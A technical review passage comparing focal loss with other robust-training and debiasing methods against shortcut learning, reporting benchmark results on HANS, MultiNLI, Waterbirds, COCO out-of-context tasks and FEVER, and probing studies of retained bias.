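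Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI with no examples in the prompt. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o more inclined to answer "not entailed". On HANS that tendency looks like better reasoning, much as it did with focal loss.

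There seem to be no published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better. Separately, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) suggests that some newer models still use cues in MultiNLI. When the nouns were removed from its sentence pairs, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. A sentence without its nouns often doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, so these models were probably relying on leftover cues or on pairs they had seen before.

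## Focal loss in wider comparisons of robust training methods

HANS tests three related shortcuts in a single task. Two broader comparisons include focal loss among many methods. On examples that break a shortcut, focal loss did about as well as standard training in one comparison and slightly worse in the other.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models in all. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. For focal loss, they searched values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 5. They tuned standard training just as much, which makes this comparison fairer than most.

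In the hardest version of the test, neither the training data nor the validation data have group labels. Methods designed for groups then have to use the classes instead, and three of the 20 can't run at all. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for some of the other 17:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
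| Focal loss | 71.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 57.9 |
| CVaR (trains on the highest-loss examples) | 75.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 62.9 | 57.8 |
| Class weights | 71.9 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| Classifier retraining with class weights | 76.3 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

Focal loss ranked 14th of the 17 methods. It beat standard training on three datasets, but two of those gains were under half a point. The third, 2.5 points on Waterbirds, is well within the noise, because standard training's results there had a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

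The average deficit of two points is not strong evidence against focal loss either. About 40% of it comes from one dataset of clinical notes, where focal loss scored 70.9% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so a single bad run may be responsible. The clearest drop is on ImageNetBG, which changes backgrounds at test time to measure how much a classifier relies on them. Accuracy on its worst class fell from 76.8% to 71.9%, with standard deviations of only about one point.

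Simple class weights did much better than focal loss on average, mostly because of a few datasets with very unequal classes. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, about nine images in ten have the same label. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 41.7% with standard training, 42.1% with focal loss and 73.7% with class weights.

Focal loss doesn't change which label an ideal classifier ranks first, although Lin and colleagues devised it for extreme class imbalance. If the rare label has a probability of 30%, the classifier still chooses the common one. Giving the rare label a class weight of 9 changes its odds from 3:7 to 27:7, so the classifier chooses it instead.

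In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) trained a network on primes of up to a billion to recognise seven special families of primes, then tested it on primes of up to $10^{16}$. Safe primes made up 3.6% of the training data. With focal loss at $\gamma = 2$, the network identified no safe primes at any scale, and none from another rare family. The experiment tested class imbalance, not shortcut learning, but people often use focal loss for rare classes.

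### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues also ask which problems each method solves. They describe an input $x$ as a set of core features, such as the shape of a bird, plus an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

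They assume that the first factor is the same in training and testing. The second can change because the attribute occurs with one label more often in training than in testing, because some values of the attribute are rare in training, or because some never occur there. The third changes when some labels are rarer in training. These are four kinds of shift, and a dataset can have several at once.

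To find out which part of a network needs fixing, they divided each one into a feature extractor and a classifier (the last layer, which turns features into a label). They trained each part either normally or with rebalanced data. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with standard training.

| Shift | What is wrong with the training data | Rebalanced features | Rebalanced classifier |
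|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes with one label too often | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some values of the attribute are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some values of the attribute never occur | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Shortcuts like the one in Waterbirds fall in the top row. Yang and colleagues measure them by the mutual information between attribute and label, scaled so that 1 means a perfect match. Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11 and MultiNLI only 0.04. Negation words predict contradiction in MultiNLI, but so few sentence pairs contain them that Yang and colleagues classify the dataset as attribute imbalance.

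They mark four datasets as having a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of cat and dog images, and a set of X-rays from two hospitals. On these four, focal loss averages 64.9%, standard training 64.7%, and classifier retraining 72.7%. Focal loss therefore makes almost no difference against shortcuts, and its overall deficit comes from other kinds of shift.

The benchmark tracks only one kind of attribute per dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on another, and their scores would not show this.

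No rebalancing method helps much when a group is missing altogether. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests this by removing one group of coloured digits from the training set. Resampling raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.7% to 16.3%. The paper's own method, which penalises reliance on the spurious cue in the network's features, reached 59.6%.

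### Retraining the classifier

Classifier retraining uses standard training first, then freezes the features and retrains the last layer on a sample with equal numbers from each class. Deep feature reweighting is similar, but retrains on a balanced part of the validation data.

That difference probably explains why deep feature reweighting reached 89.0% on Waterbirds. It trains the last layer on the Waterbirds validation images, which have balanced backgrounds, so even without group labels, using the background would do little to reduce the training loss. Classifier retraining, which uses the ordinary training images, reached 76.3%.

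These results matter for the argument's fourth premise, that a larger share of the gradient makes the network learn other features. When the training data contain a spurious correlation, standard training often seems to learn the useful features anyway, but the last layer gives them too little weight. In such cases, focal loss retrains the whole network when changing the last layer would be enough.

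The image networks in this experiment had nearly all been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so they probably had good features for birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining collections raised worst-group accuracy further. A network trained from scratch might benefit more from better features.

More recent work supports retraining the last layer. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for examples whose features lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's, and treat these as the ones that break the shortcut. Retraining the last layer with equal numbers of these and other examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.9%, and adding a step that suppresses the shortcut's features raised it to about 91%. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments,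 the full method averaged 82.0%, against 61.2% for standard training. It needs no group labels, but it learns from validation data, so on Waterbirds it has the same advantage as deep feature reweighting.

Retraining only the last layer, as deep feature reweighting does, isn't always the best choice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used training sets of only about 800 to 1,200 examples and found that Group DRO, which trains the whole network, generally corrected shortcuts better than deep feature reweighting.

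### Objects in unusual surroundings

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) instead searched ordinary photographs from COCO for examples where shortcuts fail. Each task is to decide whether a picture contains a certain object, such as a car, a cow or a kite.

They use two definitions of context, the first based on other things in the picture. Something counts as a context cue for an object if, in pictures of that object, it covers on average at least 5% more of the image than the object does. Roads are a cue for cars, and grass is a cue for cows. A picture is out of context if it shows the object but no cue covers a tenth of the image, as with a cow on pavement, or if a cue covers that much but the object is absent, as with an empty road.

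The second definition uses the gist of the scene. Five people had written captions for each picture, and Madras and Zemel turned these into numerical vectors. They compared each picture with the average for pictures that contain the object. White cows in the background of a photograph of a giraffe are out of context by this definition, even if they are standing on grass.

They kept 12 tasks in which out-of-context pictures were especially difficult for a standard model. This choice should favour the alternatives to standard training. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) on out-of-context pictures. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen picture with the object higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

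| Method | Context from other objects | Context from gist | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.691 |
| Focal loss | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.506 |
| CVaR | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.703 |
| Class weights | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.657 |
| Group weights | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.744 |
| Group DRO | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.929 |

Focal loss had the lowest average under both definitions of context, even among methods that don't use group labels. It did worse than standard training on 10 of the 12 tasks under each definition. The differences were small but larger than the variation between seeds.

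The very low Waterbirds AUC of 0.506 is hard to reconcile with the error rates. Models trained with focal loss misclassified 40.2% of the worst group, almost the same as with standard training (40.0%). A model that gets at least 59.8% of both out-of-context groups right would normally have an AUC of about 0.6 or more. Something unusual may have happened in those runs, so the results on ordinary photographs are better evidence.

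### Fewer misses and more false alarms

Focal loss looked much better by other measures. Madras and Zemel report that its error rate and log-loss (the average cross-entropy) on out-of-context pictures were similar to those of methods that use group labels. When an object appeared without its usual context, the average log-loss was 1.61 with standard training, 0.42 with Group DRO and 0.41 with focal loss.

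Both results can be true because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the pictures, while the error rate also depends on the cutoff for answering "present". Only 1–10% of the pictures in these tasks contain the object, so a standard model often answers "absent" when the context is missing. The table shows error rates for four of the tasks, using the first definition of context. The first number in each cell is the percentage of out-of-context objects that the model missed. The second is the percentage of false alarms among pictures that had the context but not the object.

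| Object | Standard training | Focal loss | Class weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 35.3 / 5.2 | 12.0 / 62.2 | 18.3 / 26.6 | 14.5 / 13.0 |
| Airplane | 13.7 / 0.2 | 5.4 / 3.9 | 5.4 / 3.8 | 5.6 / 1.2 |
| Surfboard | 37.2 / 1.3 | 18.4 / 9.2 | 17.5 / 8.0 | 16.1 / 5.1 |
| Kite | 38.8 / 0.4 | 20.6 / 6.6 | 20.6 / 6.1 | 17.6 / 3.1 |

The models trained with focal loss predicted "present" more often, so they missed fewer objects but raised more false alarms. This trade-off could be good for kites and surfboards, but it was very bad for boats. Since the AUC was no better, lowering the standard model's cutoff should have about the same effect. BERT's gain on HANS had a similar cause, except that its predictions shifted towards "not entailed".

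Focal loss shifted the answers surprisingly far, given that it shouldn't change an ideal classifier's decisions and Madras and Zemel tried only mild values of $\gamma$, from 0.2 to 1. Its error rates are also nearly identical to those for class weights on three of the four tasks. The focal loss in these experiments may have included class weights, as Lin and colleagues' version did, which could explain both results, although Madras and Zemel's formula has none. If so, the favourable result would be weak evidence that focusing on hard examples helps.

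A model can also lower its log-loss by being less confident. Confidently missing a boat incurs a large penalty, while giving every picture a probability of one half results in a log-loss of only 0.69. On the worst group in Waterbirds, focal loss made predictions less confident and reduced the log-loss from 1.03 to 0.72, but it did not reduce the error rate.

### CVaR, a harsher version of the same idea

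Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also concentrates on examples the model currently gets wrong. It minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $p$ of the training examples and ignores the rest. Written as a choice of weights $w_i$ for $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_p = \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{pN},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

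CVaR with $p = 0.05$ gives each example in the worst twentieth 20 times its usual weight. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ never increases an example's gradient by more than 22%. If focal loss fails only because it increases the influence of hard examples too little, CVaR should do clearly better.

CVaR does slightly better on shortcuts. In Madras and Zemel's experiments, it had a higher AUC than standard training under both definitions of context and on Waterbirds. Its worst-group error on Waterbirds was 35.4%, about five points lower than that of standard training. On the four datasets where Yang and colleagues found a spurious correlation, CVaR averaged about 67%, roughly 2.5 points above standard training and focal loss.

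On MultiNLI, CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 48.2%, 18 points below standard training. Mislabelled and ambiguous pairs may be responsible, since they probably make up much of the 5% of that dataset with the highest loss. CVaR was also by far the worst-calibrated method in Madras and Zemel's comparison. Giving hard examples more weight therefore helps slightly when the shortcut tends to fail on those examples, but it can do real damage when it doesn't. Neither method performed nearly as well as those that use group labels.

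### Choosing gamma without shifted data

Researchers usually choose $\gamma$ and decide when to stop training by overall accuracy on validation data, which can be high even when a model relies on a shortcut. Madras and Zemel avoided this problem by choosing $\gamma$ on out-of-context validation images. This gave focal loss an advantage it wouldn't have if the shortcut were unknown.

Yang and colleagues propose keeping the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, a rule that needs only the ordinary labels. They tested many such rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible choice.

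| Keep the model with the... | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Average, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| highest average of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| lowest cross-entropy | 12.5 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

The gap was even wider on six datasets that Yang and colleagues chose as representative. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 15.0 points when selecting by overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy also worked for choosing settings such as $\gamma$. When they used it instead of validation group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by less than two points on average.

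Choosing by lowest cross-entropy is close to what Rajič and colleagues did when they stopped training at the lowest validation loss. The large drop in performance under this rule fits their finding that HANS accuracy kept rising after the chosen stopping point. The last row gives a reason not to treat better calibration as a sign of less shortcut learning. Across Yang and colleagues' models, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with worse calibration.

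Choosing a network by worst-class accuracy works only if the shortcut noticeably lowers accuracy on one class in the validation data. The Waterbirds validation set meets this condition because half of each class breaks the shortcut. Suppose instead that 95% of each class followed it, as in training. A network that used only the background would get 95% of both classes right, while one that used only the bird's shape might get 93% right on every background. Worst-class accuracy would favor the first network, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

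It would also help little with the overlap shortcut in MultiNLI. If validation pairs resemble the training pairs, only about seven in 10,000 contradict the overlap rule, which is far too few to affect the accuracy of any class.

Good results on ordinary data can also be a misleading guide to choosing a loss function. In Kakkar's experiment, on primes of the size used in training, a model trained with asymmetric loss, a relative of focal loss, found more members of the special families than one trained with class-weighted cross-entropy. But its performance fell more steeply than the other model's on much larger primes.

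### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of shortcut remedies rarely include focal loss. Li and colleagues leave it out, and *ProME* (2026) does not list it among its baselines. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still takes many of its baseline figures from the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, so that benchmark remains the main reference.

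Copying results from one paper to another is risky because papers select models by different rules. For Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on its earlier mistakes, Li and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while Yang and colleagues got 71.2% and 48.3% without any group labels. According to *ProME*, the method normally uses group labels in the validation data to select a model, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

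In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which uses Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of the standard training baseline ranged from 20% to 84% depending on the setting.

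## Weights taken from a second model

Plain focal loss has two weaknesses as a remedy for shortcuts. It gives weight to every hard example, whatever makes it hard, and it gives less weight to a shortcut-breaking example as the model learns or memorises it. Debiased focal loss instead takes the weight from a separate bias-only model, which can use only the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson proposed this loss in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* and compared it with an older technique, product of experts.

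### Two ways to use a bias-only model

The design of the bias-only model depends on the shortcut. For the cues that crowd workers left in SNLI and MultiNLI, it is a small classifier that takes only the hypothesis as input. For the overlap heuristics, its input is a few numerical features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the share of words the two sentences have in common, and the similarity of their BERT representations.

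Write $p_b$ for the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, and $p_m$ for the probability from the main model, which earlier sections called $p_t$. Debiased focal loss is

$$\text{DFL} = -(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m$$

The original paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Since $p_b$ does not depend on the main model's parameters, the gradient is $(1-p_b)^\gamma$ times the cross-entropy gradient. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use $\gamma = 2$ in most of their experiments.

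Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If $p_b(k)$ and $p_m(k)$ are the probabilities of label $k$, the combined prediction is

$$p_c(k) = \frac{p_b(k)\,p_m(k)}{\sum_j p_b(j)\,p_m(j)}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of this combined prediction but uses it to update only the main model. If $m_k$ is the main model's raw score for label $k$ and $y$ is the correct label, the gradient is

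$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p_c(y))}{\partial m_k} = p_c(k) - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

With product of experts, when the bias-only model gives the right label a probability near 1, $p_c(y)$ is also close to 1 and the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, its contribution cancels out and leaves ordinary cross-entropy. When it gives a wrong label high probability, the main model has to favor the right label strongly enough to outweigh it. Product of experts also penalizes the wrong label that the shortcut suggests most heavily, whereas debiased focal loss does not depend on how the bias-only model divides its probability among the wrong labels.

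In both methods the two models train at the same time, and the bias-only model is discarded afterwards. Its loss never updates parameters that it shares with the main model, because that would teach the main model the shortcut. With three labels, an untrained bias-only model gives each label a probability of about one third, so every example starts with a weight of about 0.44. The weights start to differ between examples as the bias-only model learns.

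Some papers use the name "product of experts" more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) divides each example's loss by a power of a hypothesis-only model's confidence, which is closer to debiased focal loss.

### One photograph under each loss

In this example, a photograph shows a gull in a forest, and a bias-only model that uses the background gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05. The table shows the size of the loss gradient with respect to the main model's raw score as the main model learns to classify the photograph. Both focal losses use $\gamma = 2$.

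| $p_m$ | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.009 | 0.16 |

Debiased focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 0.90 in every row. Product of experts keeps updating the main model even after it is confident and correct. For a gull over the sea, where $p_b$ is 0.95, debiased focal loss multiplies the gradient by only 0.0025.

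In the earlier training set of 9,900 shortcut-consistent and 100 shortcut-breaking photographs, the shortcut-breaking ones supply only 0.008% of the gradient under plain focal loss once the network gives them a probability of 0.99 and the others 0.95. Under debiased focal loss, with the bias-only probabilities above, they supply 42%.

The second model also helps with photographs that are hard for some other reason. A blurred gull over a clear sea may have a low $p_m$, but the sea gives it a high $p_b$, so debiased focal loss gives it little weight. Label errors remain a problem. A sparrow photographed in a forest but mislabelled as a waterbird has the same $p_b$ as the gull in the forest, and its weight never falls.

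The objection that weights lose their effect in a large network applies here too. With a finished bias-only model, debiased focal loss is ordinary reweighting with fixed weights. Product of experts ends up in almost the same place. With two labels, it adds a constant $w = \log\frac{p_b}{1-p_b}$ to the main model's margin $m$, and at large margins

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(m+w)}\right) \approx e^{-w}\,e^{-m} = \frac{1-p_b}{p_b}\,e^{-m}$$

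So, late in training, it acts like a fixed weight of 19 on the gull in the forest and 1/19 on the gull over the sea. The ratio is 361, the same as for debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$. Neither method would therefore change the solution a linear classifier converges to on separable data, but BERT fine-tuning usually stops long before that limit.

### Results with a named shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both methods on HANS, on the hard subset of SNLI and on the fact verification dataset FEVER. In FEVER, a model must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Words in the claim can give away the label, as words in the hypothesis can in SNLI, so there is also a symmetric test set. Every claim in it appears with each label, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. The results are accuracies in per cent,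 with those on the ordinary test or validation set in brackets.

| Test set (model) | Cross-entropy | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (BERT) | 61.9 (84.5) | 69.3 (84.0) | 66.3 (84.2) |
| FEVER symmetric (BERT) | 56.5 (86.0) | 64.0 (83.1) | 66.3 (86.5) |
| SNLI hard subset (BERT) | 80.5 (90.5) | 83.0 (89.6) | 82.2 (90.1) |
| SNLI hard subset (InferSent) | 68.9 (84.2) | 73.1 (73.5) | 73.7 (80.4) |

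Debiased focal loss does not seem very sensitive to gamma on HANS. Another group's reweighting method, which is equivalent to $\gamma = 1$, scored 69.2%. With $\gamma = 3$, chosen using HANS itself, accuracy reached 72.0%.

The HANS gain of 7.4 points is almost the same as the 7.3 that Rajič and colleagues got from plain focal loss with early stopping, but it is more convincing because the baseline was trained for its full three passes. The separate scores for each label still raise the same doubt as before. Averaged over the three heuristics, debiased focal loss raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 25.4% to 48.5% and lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.4% to 90.0%. The discrimination measure $d'$ fell from about 1.5 to 1.2; it was 1.4 with product of experts.

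If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, the best overall accuracy a model can reach by moving its cutoff is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the cross-entropy model this is about 77%, well above what either method achieved. The estimate is rough, but there is no evidence in the HANS results that a second model made BERT better at telling entailed pairs from the others.

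The FEVER results are more convincing. If a model favours "refutes" whenever a claim contains a negation, making it answer "refutes" less often overall would not remove the difference between claims with and without a negation. The model has to rely more on the evidence to do well on the symmetric set, so gains of 7.5 and 9.8 points suggest that it relied less on the claim.

### The costs

Debiased focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary data only slightly, but it lowered InferSent's accuracy on SNLI from 84.2% to 73.5%. InferSent gained four points on the hard pairs, but since about 67% of SNLI pairs are in the easy subset, its accuracy on those must have fallen from about 92% to 74%. Product of experts raised accuracy on the hard pairs slightly more and lowered overall accuracy by only four points.

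A bias-only model helps only against the shortcut it was built for. Training BERT against hypothesis cues left its HANS accuracy at 60.6%, slightly below the baseline of 61.9%. Training it against the overlap heuristics raised accuracy on the hard subset of mismatched MultiNLI by only 0.1 points. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged the outputs of both bias-only models, debiased focal loss raised accuracy from 61.9% to 69.1% on HANS and from 77.6% to 78.4% on the hard subset. Averaging does not address shortcuts that researchers have yet to identify.

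Robustness to one shortcut also does not guarantee much robustness on other datasets. BERT models trained on SNLI with debiased focal loss beat the baseline on ten other datasets by 0.7 to 1.7 points, but the researchers chose gamma using each target dataset's validation data, which someone facing an unknown shift would not have.

### Weak and briefly trained models

Several methods replace the hand-built bias-only model with one that is likely to learn shortcuts by itself. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, use a copy of the main model trained on a small random sample. To test whether such a copy would learn shortcuts, they added a number to 30% of MultiNLI examples as an artificial cue that usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the number indicated the correct label and nearly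 0% where it indicated a wrong one.

Stopping the second model's training early did not produce useful weights, because most of its predictions had a probability of only about 0.4. Training it for three passes on 2,000 examples made it much more confident. The main model is then trained with a weight of $1-p_b$, which is debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 1$. HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% from a hand-built model. Gradually flattening the second model's probabilities during training, which makes the examples' weights more similar, raised accuracy to 69.7%.

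On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, the method raised the F1 score for non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 for a hand-built model. This score combines how many non-paraphrases a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. The F1 score for true paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 43.7, so part of the gain again comes from the model predicting "non-paraphrase" more often.

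In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues use a small model instead of a briefly trained one. Their weak learner has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main BERT model. It correctly classifies 67% of MultiNLI but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. They read 1,000 training pairs that it got confidently wrong and found that it had learned the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset without any instructions. It had answered "contradiction" in 46% of the pairs, nearly always because the hypothesis contained a negation, and "entailment" in 51%, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared many words.

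Using this model in a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by three points. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss made both changes on HANS smaller, with accuracy of 41.4% on non-entailed pairs and 94.5% on entailed pairs. Sanh and colleagues also confirmed that the method needs counterexamples. When an artificial cue was right for nearly every training pair, the main model's accuracy dropped too, because there were too few mistakes to learn from.

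The second model can share layers with the main model. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) builds it on the main model's shallow layers and trains both together.

### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Nam and colleagues designed Learning from Failure for images. It trains two networks side by side and makes the first as biased as possible. The biased network uses the generalized cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu, so it concentrates on whatever is already easy. If $\ell_b$ and $\ell_m$ are the cross-entropies of the biased and main networks on an example, the main network's weight is

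$$w = \frac{\ell_b}{\ell_b+\ell_m}$$

For a photograph of a gull in a forest, $\ell_b$ might stay at 3.0 while $\ell_m$ falls from 3.0 to 0.1. The weight then rises from 0.50 to 0.97, whereas plain focal loss would almost stop training on the photograph. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the method removes the need to specify the bias. It does assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real feature.

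Just Train Twice is a simpler method. It trains a network for a short time, then trains a second network with a fixed extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports that it raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 71.8%. Training on MultiNLI took eight hours instead of four.

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) apply debiased focal loss to a different signal. Their second model uses the main model's internal representation of an example to predict whether the main model will get that example right. It is never given the task's labels. If the prediction is easy, they assume that the main model is relying on something superficial and reduce the example's weight, whether the main model is predictably right or predictably wrong. In tweet sentiment classification, BLIND reduced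 a measure of the accuracy gap between two dialects of English from 0.267 to 0.240. A version given each tweet's dialect reduced it to 0.124, and Just Train Twice reduced it to 0.194.

### Minimax training

A weak model's shortcuts may not be the ones that the main model learns. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, avoid this by training the second model on the main model's own losses. The second model $g_\phi$ gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and the two models pull in opposite directions:

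$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i g_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

The main model $f_\theta$ first trains normally for three passes, so that it learns the shortcuts. After that, each step updates the main model to lower the weighted loss and the second model to raise it. The second model could raise the loss just by giving every example a weight of 1, so the researchers rescale the weights to average 1 in each batch. They also add a constant to every weight so that the easy examples still contribute to training.

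Like focal loss, this method gives more weight where the main model's loss is high. But the second model is a small network whose only inputs are the label and an average of the word vectors, so it cannot easily single out one sentence pair and has to find kinds of pairs with high losses. This probably helps a useful pair keep its weight after the main model has memorised it, as long as similar pairs remain hard. An isolated label error should also matter less, although Korakakis and Vlachos list noisy labels as a weakness.

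HANS accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.8%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Reversing the weights, so that the pairs with the largest weights got the smallest, lowered HANS accuracy to 59.6%. This is below the level from standard training, which shows that the second model had learned something useful about which pairs to emphasise. Removing the added constant, so that easy pairs could drop out of training entirely, lowered MultiNLI accuracy to 80.1% and HANS accuracy to 69.9%.

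The paper's examples are less helpful. It lists "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors" among the easy entailment pairs with low weights, but the first sentence does not entail the second.

The table compares the main methods with their own baselines.

| Method | Source of the weights | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased focal loss | Small classifier given overlap features | 61.9 → 69.3 | 84.5 → 84.0 |
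| Self-debiasing (Utama and colleagues) | Copy of the main model trained on a small sample | 61.5 → 69.7 | 84.5 → 82.3 |
| Weak learner (Sanh and colleagues) | Much smaller BERT | 62.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Just Train Twice | Mistakes of a first network | 62.4 → 71.8 | 84.9 → 84.1 |
| Minimax training | Network trained to raise the main model's loss | 62.6 → 72.8 | 84.4 → 83.6 |

The methods that don't require the shortcut to be named score about as well as the one that does. The scores come from different experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little. All the scores are below the 77% that a better cutoff alone might achieve.

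### What remains inside the model

A model can stop acting on a shortcut while still representing it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal representation. They froze each trained BERT model and trained a linear probe on its representations of sentence pairs to detect a cue, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs had the cue.

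A probe's accuracy is a crude measure, because a probe with enough data may succeed even when the information is hard to extract. They therefore also measured how quickly it learned. The probe trains on a growing share of the pairs and predicts the next batch each time. Better predictions mean that fewer bits are needed to transmit the correct answers. Compression is the number of bits needed by guessing, divided by the number needed with the probe:

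$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A value of 1 means the representation does not help, and higher values mean the cue is easier to extract. These are some results on MultiNLI, along with accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs for the same heuristic.

| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
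| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as bias model | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The models that did best on HANS had the most accessible cues. Within debiased focal loss, raising gamma from 1 to 4 made the cues even more accessible. Accessibility and robustness rose together in six of the seven combinations of cue and dataset. The exception was negation in MultiNLI, where some methods made the cue more accessible without improving accuracy on the hard subset. On SNLI, two debiased models had less accessible overlap cues than the baseline but still did better on HANS, so greater robustness does not require more accessible cues.

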